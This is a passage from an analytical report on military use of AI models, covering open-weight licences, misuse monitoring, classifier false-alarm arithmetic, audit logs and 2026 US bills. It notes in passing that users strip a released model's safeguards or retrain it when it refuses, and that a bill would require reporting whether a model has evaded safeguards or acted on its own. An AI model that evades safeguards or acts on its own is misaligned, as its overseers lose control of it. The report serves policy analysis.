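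The paper is very good evidence that the researchers broke Meta's policy, because they named the model they used, but much weaker evidence that the PLA gained anything. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* notes that the paper doesn't specify exactly what the chatbot was for, and that Llama 2 was already an old, small model by then.

Meta called the use unauthorised, but the researchers already had a copy of the model. The public learned of the project only because the researchers published a paper and journalists read it. A military laboratory that did the same work without publishing it might never have been noticed.

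### Exceptions for approved governments

Within days, Meta's president of global affairs announced that American national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite the ban (Clegg, 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*). This exception probably wasn't just a reaction to the news about ChatBIT, because some contractors had already started using it. TechRadar's *Meta is letting the US military use its Llama AI model* reports that the arms maker Lockheed Martin had built Llama into its AI system, and that Oracle was using it to combine aircraft maintenance documents.

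The exception also covered Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025, Meta extended it to more allies in Europe and Asia, according to MediaPost's *Meta Makes Its AI Models Available To US Military, Government Allies*. Meta was also working directly with a US Army support command on a pilot project to speed up routine repairs. Meta knew who its customer was on that project, so it could ask the same questions that any other supplier could.

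Meta kept the ban in its public terms. Its policy for Llama 4, released in 2025, forbids military use and espionage, according to the copy kept by ScanCode LicenseDB, a public collection of licence texts. The Llama 3 policy, which contains the same ban, was still on Meta's website in August 2026. An intelligence officer in Canberra may therefore use Llama to summarise an intercepted message, but one in Beijing may not. Meta now mostly restricts who may use the model, as export control lists often do, although its original reason for the ban was that military uses can kill people.

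### Meta's newer models

Llama is no longer Meta's main family of models. In 2026 the company introduced Muse Spark, initially without publishing its weights. It then released the weights of two newer models on quite different terms.

The smaller one, Muse Glimmer, came out in August. Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reports that it has 30 billion weights, runs on a computer with a single consumer graphics chip, and comes under the Apache 2.0 licence. That is a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. If the ChatBIT researchers repeated their project with Muse Glimmer, they would have a much newer model, more than twice the size of the one they used, without breaking any use restriction in its licence.

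The larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October under a licence Meta wrote itself. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, says that users must accept an acceptable-use policy, which also covers models they derive from Muse Spark Open. He doesn't say whether the policy mentions military use. He calls the licence "unproven in court" and expects many people to ignore it and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

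### Why the licence is so hard to enforce

When someone downloads a model, the provider learns at most what that person types into a form. The person can then give copies to anyone, and the provider receives no record of what the model does and can't delete the copies. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, noted in a commentary on ChatBIT that users can also modify a released model for purposes its maker never intended.

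Export law doesn't fill the gap, because it largely excludes published software. The provider can sue, but it would have to prove that the defendant used the model and was bound by the licence. If a breach ended the defendant's right to use the model, the provider might sue for copyright infringement, though it isn't settled whether copyright protects model weights. The provider would also struggle to show a financial loss, since it gave the model away.

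Even a strong case against the Academy of Military Science would probably achieve little. An American court might find the academy immune from suit because it is part of a foreign state. If Meta won, it would still have to persuade Chinese authorities to enforce the judgment against the Chinese army.

Meta has required products that use its open models to display a phrase such as "Built with Muse". Lambert says almost nobody complies, even though anyone can check by looking at the product. A ban on military use is probably much harder to enforce, because breaches happen inside government buildings, where outsiders can't see them.

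The licence has more force against companies that Meta can sue. If a drone maker in a country that Meta hasn't approved wanted to use Llama 4, its lawyers would probably tell it to choose another model, because an investor or a large customer might later ask about the licence. The ban could therefore stop a careful company in a friendly country but not the PLA.

Meta also has some influence over the cloud companies that run its models for others. Muse Spark Open is available through several of them, and according to Lambert a company needs a separate licence from Meta if its whole business makes more than $20 million a month. Meta could use those agreements to require checks on military customers. But a customer can avoid the cloud companies by running the model on its own computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that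 two Apple desktops are enough.

### Rifles and weights

Small arms are the nearest equivalent to downloadable models in the arms trade. They are cheap, easy to hide, last for decades, and pass through many hands after the first sale. Exporters often lose track of them. Sweden, for example, sold recoilless rifles to India that later turned up with Myanmar's army.

Serial numbers, sales records and inspections can often show where an exported rifle was diverted, and the exporter can then stop selling to that buyer. A provider that publishes model weights gives them to everyone, so there is no named first buyer and nobody has to divert them. Copying the weights also leaves nothing missing for an inspection to find.

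A government that can't recover the rifles may still limit their use by controlling the supply of ammunition. A model needs chips and electricity, so American controls on chips may do more to limit the military use of a published model than its licence does, at least if the model needs a data centre. They would do very little to limit the use of Muse Glimmer, which doesn't need one.

### Downloadable models on military networks

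American armed forces now want downloadable models as well as closed ones. Two of the eight companies that reached agreements for classified networks in May 2026, NVIDIA and Reflection, supply or plan to supply such models. Emil Michael called open source "a new effort here at the department", according to Breaking Defense. But Meta (2025) had already said that Amazon Web Services and Snowflake, a data company, were expanding the military's access to Llama on highly sensitive networks.

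Reflection announced its first model, Beam, only in October, more than five months after the agreement. The public licences these companies choose will probably matter little to the department, because it has separate agreements with them.

The PLA no longer needs an American model either. Lambert estimates that until mid-October more than twenty downloadable Chinese models were better than the best Western one, and he still ranks Muse Spark Open behind two of them. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the Chinese state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that ran on AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

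DeepSeek, like Meta, has loosened its licence restrictions on military use. Its 2023 model licence prohibited such use, but in January 2025 it released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use. Developers may have decided that a ban they can't enforce isn't worth the trouble it causes other users. They also compete for programmers, who prefer simple licences.

William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters in 2024 that he didn't see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", according to Profit's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. He was thinking mainly of how closely American and Chinese scientists work together. Two years later China has its own models, so withholding an American one would hinder the PLA less. It could still hinder an armed group or a small state that lacks the money or contacts to get a comparable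 model, although either can download the Chinese models too.

### What a military gains, and what outsiders gain

The best military argument for downloadable weights is that no supplier can take them away. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying "solely" on one model, regardless of one's view of the dispute with Anthropic. A department with its own copy of a published model doesn't need the developer's permission to keep using it. Its engineers can also retrain the model if it refuses a lawful order, which addresses much of what Michael feared about Claude.

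The department would still depend on a developer to release the next version. Meta's decision to keep the first Muse Spark closed shows how quickly a supply of free models can stop. Using several suppliers of downloadable models would reduce this risk, just as using several suppliers of closed models would.

The same independence would protect an army that used the model to plan attacks on civilians. If Unit 8200 had kept its recordings on its own servers and searched them with a downloaded model, Microsoft would have had no service to disable.

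Outsiders also benefit because they can test the model. A human rights group could check, without anyone's permission, how often the model's summaries leave out doubts about a source, and other researchers could repeat the test on the same version. With a closed model, the provider can refuse access or change the model between tests.

Such tests would reveal less about what an army uses. The PLA researchers trained Llama further to make ChatBIT, and a test of the original might miss errors that this training introduced. Inspecting the weights helps only a little, since researchers can't yet tell from them how a model will behave. Public testing is still valuable, but the most important test for a military system is of the adapted version, which the military is unlikely to share.

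Publishing a model's weights means giving up control over who uses it. The provider may lose less control over how they use it than it seems, because Anthropic couldn't see or stop the department's use of Claude on a classified network either. For a provider that sells only to such networks, the main choice left is which governments get a copy. That choice is worth keeping if the model is much better than anything an abusive army could otherwise get, but worth much less if a free model is almost as good.

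### What a provider should do before release

Once a provider publishes a model's weights, it can't repeat its checks before renewing a contract or withhold a licence key after a complaint. Under the UN Guiding Principles, it should still try to prevent foreseeable harm, so it has to do most of that work before release.

The provider should ask what an army or armed group could do with the model that it couldn't do with models already available. It should also test the model after trying to remove its safeguards, because it can expect users to do the same. As ChatBIT illustrates, a military laboratory will adapt a model before using it, so the provider would learn little about what such a laboratory could make of the model by testing only the refusals of the released version.

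Meta did some of this for Muse Spark Open. It gave the model extra safety training because the company's usual filters wouldn't be there, and it says the model met the release thresholds in Meta's risk framework. That framework covers what Meta considers the most severe risks, so a model would be unlikely to fail it for being able to summarise intelligence reports for an air force. It's also hard to see how training could prevent that use, because newspapers and hospitals want the same ability to summarise.

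If a provider can't remove a dangerous ability, it can delay the release or keep the model closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta intends to keep Muse Wonder, its more advanced model, proprietary. A provider can also run a model as a service for some months before it publishes the weights, and study how people try to misuse it. Requests from soldiers would be especially useful to study, though armed forces that want to hide what they are doing may wait until they can download the model.

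Some duties continue after the release. The provider can publish errors it discovers, such as a tendency to omit warnings about unreliable sources, and tell users not to rely on the model for choosing targets. It can also refuse technical help to an army that it has good reason to think is committing crimes. Refusing would be sensible legally too, because sending engineers to improve one army's version, unlike publishing a model for everyone, does not look like the ordinary service in *Taamneh*.

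If the model in the hypothetical sale were published, the integrator would not have to negotiate with the provider. It could download the weights, build its intelligence system and install it at the ministry without telling the provider. There would be no separate agreement with the ministry, no quarterly audit and no key to renew. If an air strike later killed a family, the provider might never learn that its model had been involved. If it did learn, it could publish a warning or change its next model.

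## What a provider can detect, prove and stop

A provider that runs its own service can look for misuse, while one that publishes its model's weights may learn of it only from the news. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Most of what providers have published about detecting misuse concerns strangers who open accounts and hide what they are doing. The same methods apply only partly to a defence ministry with a signed contract.

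### How monitoring works

Monitoring begins with checks on who the customer is, where its requests come from and how it pays. The provider may demand proof of identity if something looks wrong. A ministry's identity is rarely in doubt, but it is useful to know which office holds the account, because a pensions department and an air force intelligence unit need different limits.

The provider may also keep request logs, which record what each user asked, what the model answered and when. Some customers insist that the provider keep nothing. In that case, a usage classifier can still block a request as it arrives, but nobody can later reconstruct what an account did over a month.

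A usage classifier typically scores each request or answer for how likely it is to break a rule. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system blocks the request or flags it for a closer look. A lower threshold catches more violations but also raises more false alarms.

Providers can also study traffic without reading individual conversations. A model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names, and software groups similar descriptions. Staff see only the larger groups. They might notice that "ranking buildings by links to armed groups" had grown from zero to three percent of an account's traffic, without seeing which buildings were ranked. This method suits customers with secrets, though on some networks even a group's label would be secret. It is poor at finding rare breaches because a handful of requests may not form a group.

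Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and interpret them. If the customer is an army, the reviewers may need security clearances. Cleared engineers on site may also see what an officer does with an answer, which request logs don't record.

Many investigations start with a tip. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists intelligence partners and public sources alongside the company's own detection tools. In 2026, OpenAI broke up a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp (*Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026). Providers lose most of this help on a classified network, because a rival company cannot notice the same customer and has no right to discuss it.

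### What providers have caught

The 11.4 million bans are poor evidence of how much misuse Anthropic catches. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025, so the number rose more than sixteenfold in a year. But the newer page also covers breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and its rules on supported countries, while the older one mentions only the acceptable-use policy. One organisation can also account for thousands of bans. Anthropic says the Chinese company Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to reach Claude.

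About 398,000 banned users appealed in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11 percent of the appeals and 0.4 percent of all bans. Neither percentage is an error rate, because people with fake accounts have little reason to appeal and some people with real accounts give up. The page gives no false-alarm rate for Anthropic's classifiers.

Individual cases are better evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. It had banned many more in that period, but only these had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques thoroughly.

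Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the cases closest to military use, six operations connected with conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic notes that governments, UN panels and outside investigators used to reconstruct such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources.

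Monitoring on a provider's own service can find serious weapons work, though sometimes late. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how many similar groups its monitoring missed.

None of the six was a military customer with a contract. In one case, a Chinese researcher built software that ranked an opponent's radars, missile batteries and command posts by value and vulnerability, and partway through the project changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. Anthropic linked the account to Chinese research institutions, including the military academy whose researchers had built a chatbot on Llama, and banned it. But Anthropic's terms for Claude Gov allowed American planners to compare possible targets as long as people made the decisions. Even a classifier that recognised target-ranking perfectly would therefore have flagged permitted work along with breaches.

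### Ten million requests a day

Even a fairly accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them break the provider's rules on military use. If the classifier flags 95 percent of the violations and 0.5 percent of the permitted requests, it will flag 95 violations and about 50,000 permitted requests each day. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any search for something rare.

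The classifier would flag 95 violations. It would also flag 0.5 percent of the other 9,999,900 requests, which is about 50,000. Only about one flag in 527 would be an actual violation. At five minutes per flag, the provider would need more than 500 people working eight hours a day to review them all.

A second check would help a great deal. Suppose a slower and more capable model rereads every flag, keeps 90 percent of the genuine ones and clears 99 percent of the false ones. Reviewers would then get about 86 genuine flags and 500 false ones, so roughly one flag in seven would be genuine, and six people could read them all. But the provider would miss about 14 violations a day instead of five, and the improvement may be smaller in practice because models often misclassify the same text.

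Providers can also look at whole accounts. If 25 of the day's violations came from one account, the first classifier would flag about 24 of them. An ordinary account that sent 200 requests a day would average one false flag. A provider could notice that difference without reading any of the requests.

False alarms cluster too. A toxicologist who asks about poisons every morning may set off the same classifier each time. An air force office whose lawful job is to study targets would draw more flags than nearly any civilian account, so a provider would have to adjust the classifier to that office's contract before the flags were of much use.

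False alarms do more harm if the classifier blocks requests instead of flagging them. In the example, it would refuse 50,000 harmless requests a day. On a military network, one of those might be a medic's request to translate what a wounded prisoner is saying. A provider could reasonably block only the clearest violations automatically and send other flagged requests to reviewers, but the model would then answer most forbidden requests before anyone reviewed them.

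### What a request does not reveal

An officer asks which bridges in a district can carry a forty-tonne vehicle. The officer may be planning a route for supply trucks or choosing a bridge to destroy. The question and the correct answer could be the same in both cases.

Anthropic has met the same problem in biology. Some researchers used Claude to study toxins that could lead to painkillers or weapons, and Anthropic's classifier let most of the work through by design. The company concluded that in such technical fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because it can't reliably identify the user's intent. It also wants evidence about the user's institution and some data retention. These measures would help less with an army, where the people who plan supply routes may share an office and an account with those who choose targets.

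Even known bad actors do much innocent work. Anthropic searched thirty days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It also connected nine accounts to a Russian team designing an attack-drone swarm, but eight of the accounts had been used only for ordinary freelance work.

The decisive act may also happen outside the provider's systems. A consultant for Mali's national security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting communications on every mobile network in the country and compiling files on targets. Claude helped write the software but did not analyse the files. Anthropic could see the code being written, but it couldn't have learned from the requests whose phone the authorities later tapped or what happened to that person.

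Secrecy limits what reviewers can examine even when the provider has the data. A general may not want a software company to know which village the army is studying, even if the company's reviewers have clearances. Microsoft did not open the Israeli defense ministry's files, even though it controlled the servers that held them.

### Detecting, proving, stopping and remedying

Enforcement has four parts, and a provider may be able to do one but not the next. Detecting means noticing a possible breach. Proving means establishing who did what, well enough to justify action. Stopping means preventing the use from continuing. Remedying means repairing the harm, for example by correcting a fault in the model, giving evidence to investigators or compensating victims.

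The grades below assume a competent provider that wants to enforce its policy. Classified networks have two rows because OpenAI says it runs its own safety software on one of these networks, while Anthropic had no such access.

| Deployment route | Detecting | Proving | Stopping | Remedying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service | Good for repeated or obvious breaches, poor for ambiguous ones | Fair; logs show requests but not their results | Good | Poor; the provider rarely knows who was harmed |
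| Cloud account | Fair if the provider receives the data, otherwise poor | Fair or poor, depending on what the customer lets the companies keep | Fair; the provider may need the cloud company to act | Poor |
| Classified network with the provider's safety software | Possibly good, but untested in public | Fair in private, poor in public because of secrecy | Possibly good, if the contract and the government allow it | Poor |
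| Classified network run by the customer | Very poor | Very poor unless the customer opens its logs | Very poor; the provider can only withhold updates | Very poor |
| Downloaded weights | Almost none | Poor, unless the user publishes the work | None | Very poor; the provider can publish a warning |

Even on its own service, a provider has difficulty proving who a user is or what they are trying to do. In June 2026 OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose users wrote like people in China's public security system. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) says the company could not establish exactly which institution they belonged to. OpenAI had enough evidence to close the accounts, but a court would have required more. When the customer is a ministry, the provider knows its name from the contract but has to prove what it was trying to do.

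A ban also does not undo the help a user has already received. By the time Anthropic acted, the Yemeni group had built simulation software that ran without Claude. Anthropic also banned a platform serving foreign virologists, but its operator was back within days. A defence ministry can't easily return under a false name, so a cut-off may work better against a contracted customer than against a stranger. But the ministry can turn to another supplier, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI already combine several companies' models.

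Providers get poor grades for remedying harm on every route because they rarely know who was harmed. If a provider discovered that its model had confused two addresses, it could correct the fault, which would protect other families in future but would not help the family already harmed.

### A checker who is not the provider

Someone with access to the customer's records could do much of what a provider cannot. In the United States, the Pentagon's inspector general already has broad powers to obtain the department's documents and question its staff. The office's audits of American weapons in Ukraine and Israel produced figures that no arms company could have collected. It could also audit the department's use of a language model, counting how many requests led to a proposed target and how often an officer rejected one. It could then publish the totals without identifying the targets.

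The office's independence is limited. By law, the secretary can halt an audit that touches on intelligence or operational plans, but must give Congress the reasons. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. The office can also only make recommendations, so the department can accept a finding and do little about it.

Congressional committees can hold secret hearings, demand documents and withhold funding. They lack the staff and time to read the requests sent to a model, so they are better suited to examining whether a contract permits the surveillance of Americans. They also depend on the department's cooperation, which can be slow, as Senator Warren's attempts to get the text of the classified-network agreements show.

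A cleared outside auditor could read the requests themselves, but the chance of finding a violation would depend on how the auditor chose the sample. In the base-rate example, an auditor who picked 1,000 of the day's 10 million requests at random would have about a one percent chance of finding a violation. If the auditor picked 1,000 of the flagged requests instead, the chance would be about 85 percent. An auditor therefore needs the classifier's scores as well as the logs. The government's copy of Claude already had a tool that scored prompts, so this kind of audit would not have required much new technology.

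Random samples are much better at catching a routine breach than a rare one. If one request in ten at the invented ministry asked for a target list, an auditor who read fifty requests chosen at random would almost certainly find one. The quarterly audit in the due diligence file could therefore show that the ministry had changed what it used the model for, but it could easily miss a single terrible request.

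The auditor also has to trust the log. A tamper-evident log makes later changes visible by linking each entry to the one before it. The system runs the new entry, together with the previous entry's fingerprint, through a mathematical function that produces a short string of characters:

fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

Here H is a hash function, which gives a different result if even one letter of the input changes. Suppose entry 4,812 is the officer's request for a ranked list of buildings. If somebody deletes or rewrites it, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. Each evening the ministry sends the auditor the day's last fingerprint, which reveals nothing useful about the requests. At the next audit, the auditor recalculates the chain and compares the results with the fingerprints the ministry sent.

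A mismatch proves that someone altered the record after the ministry sent the fingerprint, but it doesn't recover the missing entry or show why someone removed it. The auditor would also have to inspect how the system creates its log, because a matching chain doesn't show that the system recorded every request.

Wei and Shu propose a fuller record for military systems, covering the model's version, the prompts, the rules that applied, any human intervention and the outcome of the action, which would fill the largest gap in a provider's own logs. They want the state to own this record, along with the system's limits and the final approval of any action, partly because an army may otherwise be unable to find out why a supplier's model refused something. Their paper argues for a design and reports no experiment. State ownership is reasonable for operational secrets, but it only protects the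 state from its supplier. The law would also have to let an inspector or a court read the record to protect anyone from the state.

### The bills of 2026

Congress has considered requiring such records. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require autonomous weapons and military AI systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Operators would need a way to intervene or stop the system. The department would also keep a central file of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

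These requirements are useful, especially the one on target selection, because investigators could compare a strike with the reasons recorded before it. The draft also helps define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that OpenAI's weapons limit largely depends on. But the records would belong to the department, and the testing office that would check whether systems work as expected faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

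Most of the language came from a bill that Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier, and some came from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin had bills of their own. The committee's version is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. It bans using AI in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon but omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted.

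*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and a Senate committee had passed the Senate's. The AI provisions were therefore still proposals. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits in the bill.

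Gillibrand and a Republican, Jim Banks, have proposed a separate bill on AI suppliers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that it would cover companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million. They would have to tell the department who can reach their model weights, how they secure their models and whether a model has evaded safeguards or acted on its own. They would also have to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

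This bill would give the department more information about its suppliers, which addresses a legitimate worry about theft and sabotage. But Vincent describes nothing in it that would help a provider or an outsider learn whether a military office had broken a limit on use. The bill might even expose how little providers can see, because a company can report worrying behaviour on a closed network only if someone there tells the company about it.

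### The legal risk of knowing

A provider may become liable if it learns of a crime by monitoring its customers and keeps helping. It also risks a charge of wilful blindness if it refuses to investigate a credible warning.

Automated monitoring makes it hard to say when a provider "knows" about a breach. The company in the base-rate example knows that some customers break the rules every day, but such general knowledge, like Twitter's in *Taamneh*, is unlikely to make it an accomplice to any particular act. Its legal risk is much greater once an employee has read and understood an incriminating request.

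Most flags fall between these two cases because nobody has read them. If only one flag in 527 is genuine, leaving one unread for a week looks like ordinary understaffing. If a second check has raised the proportion to one in seven, and the same ministry's account is flagged every morning, a prosecutor could ask why nobody read the flags. More accurate monitoring makes neglect harder to excuse. A Dutch court might even treat a one-in-seven probability as the considerable chance its test requires, but only if the flag concerned a war crime, not just a breach of the provider's policy.

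A provider that can monitor is probably safer doing so. Journalists and campaigners write to companies about what they find, so a provider that doesn't monitor will eventually learn of suspected misuse anyway, but without its own evidence of what happened. Logs can also clear a provider by showing that officers never asked the model about a house that the air force bombed. The main risk is monitoring and then failing to act, which a provider can reduce by deciding in advance who reads a serious flag, how quickly, and who may suspend the account.

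A provider that can't see into a closed network faces this dilemma mainly when someone offers it information. If it has a good reason to decline the information, such as an employee not having clearance, it should write that reason down.

American law already addresses a similar problem. Online companies must report child sexual abuse material once they know about it, but they have no general duty to search for it, and the law limits their liability for making reports. Anthropic searches anyway and made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Most resulted from software that compares files with known images. Congress could offer AI providers similar protection if they reported suspected war crimes or illegal surveillance and promptly stopped helping.

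The comparison is imperfect because there is no database of known unlawful target lists to check requests against. It would also be harder to decide who should receive the reports. Reports of abuse material go to a national clearinghouse that has no stake in protecting the offender. A provider that caught a military office breaking a limit would ordinarily complain to the department that runs the office, and if the requests were classified, it could not lawfully tell the public. A reporting law would need to name other recipients, perhaps the inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees, and protect the provider from losing its contract for reporting to them.
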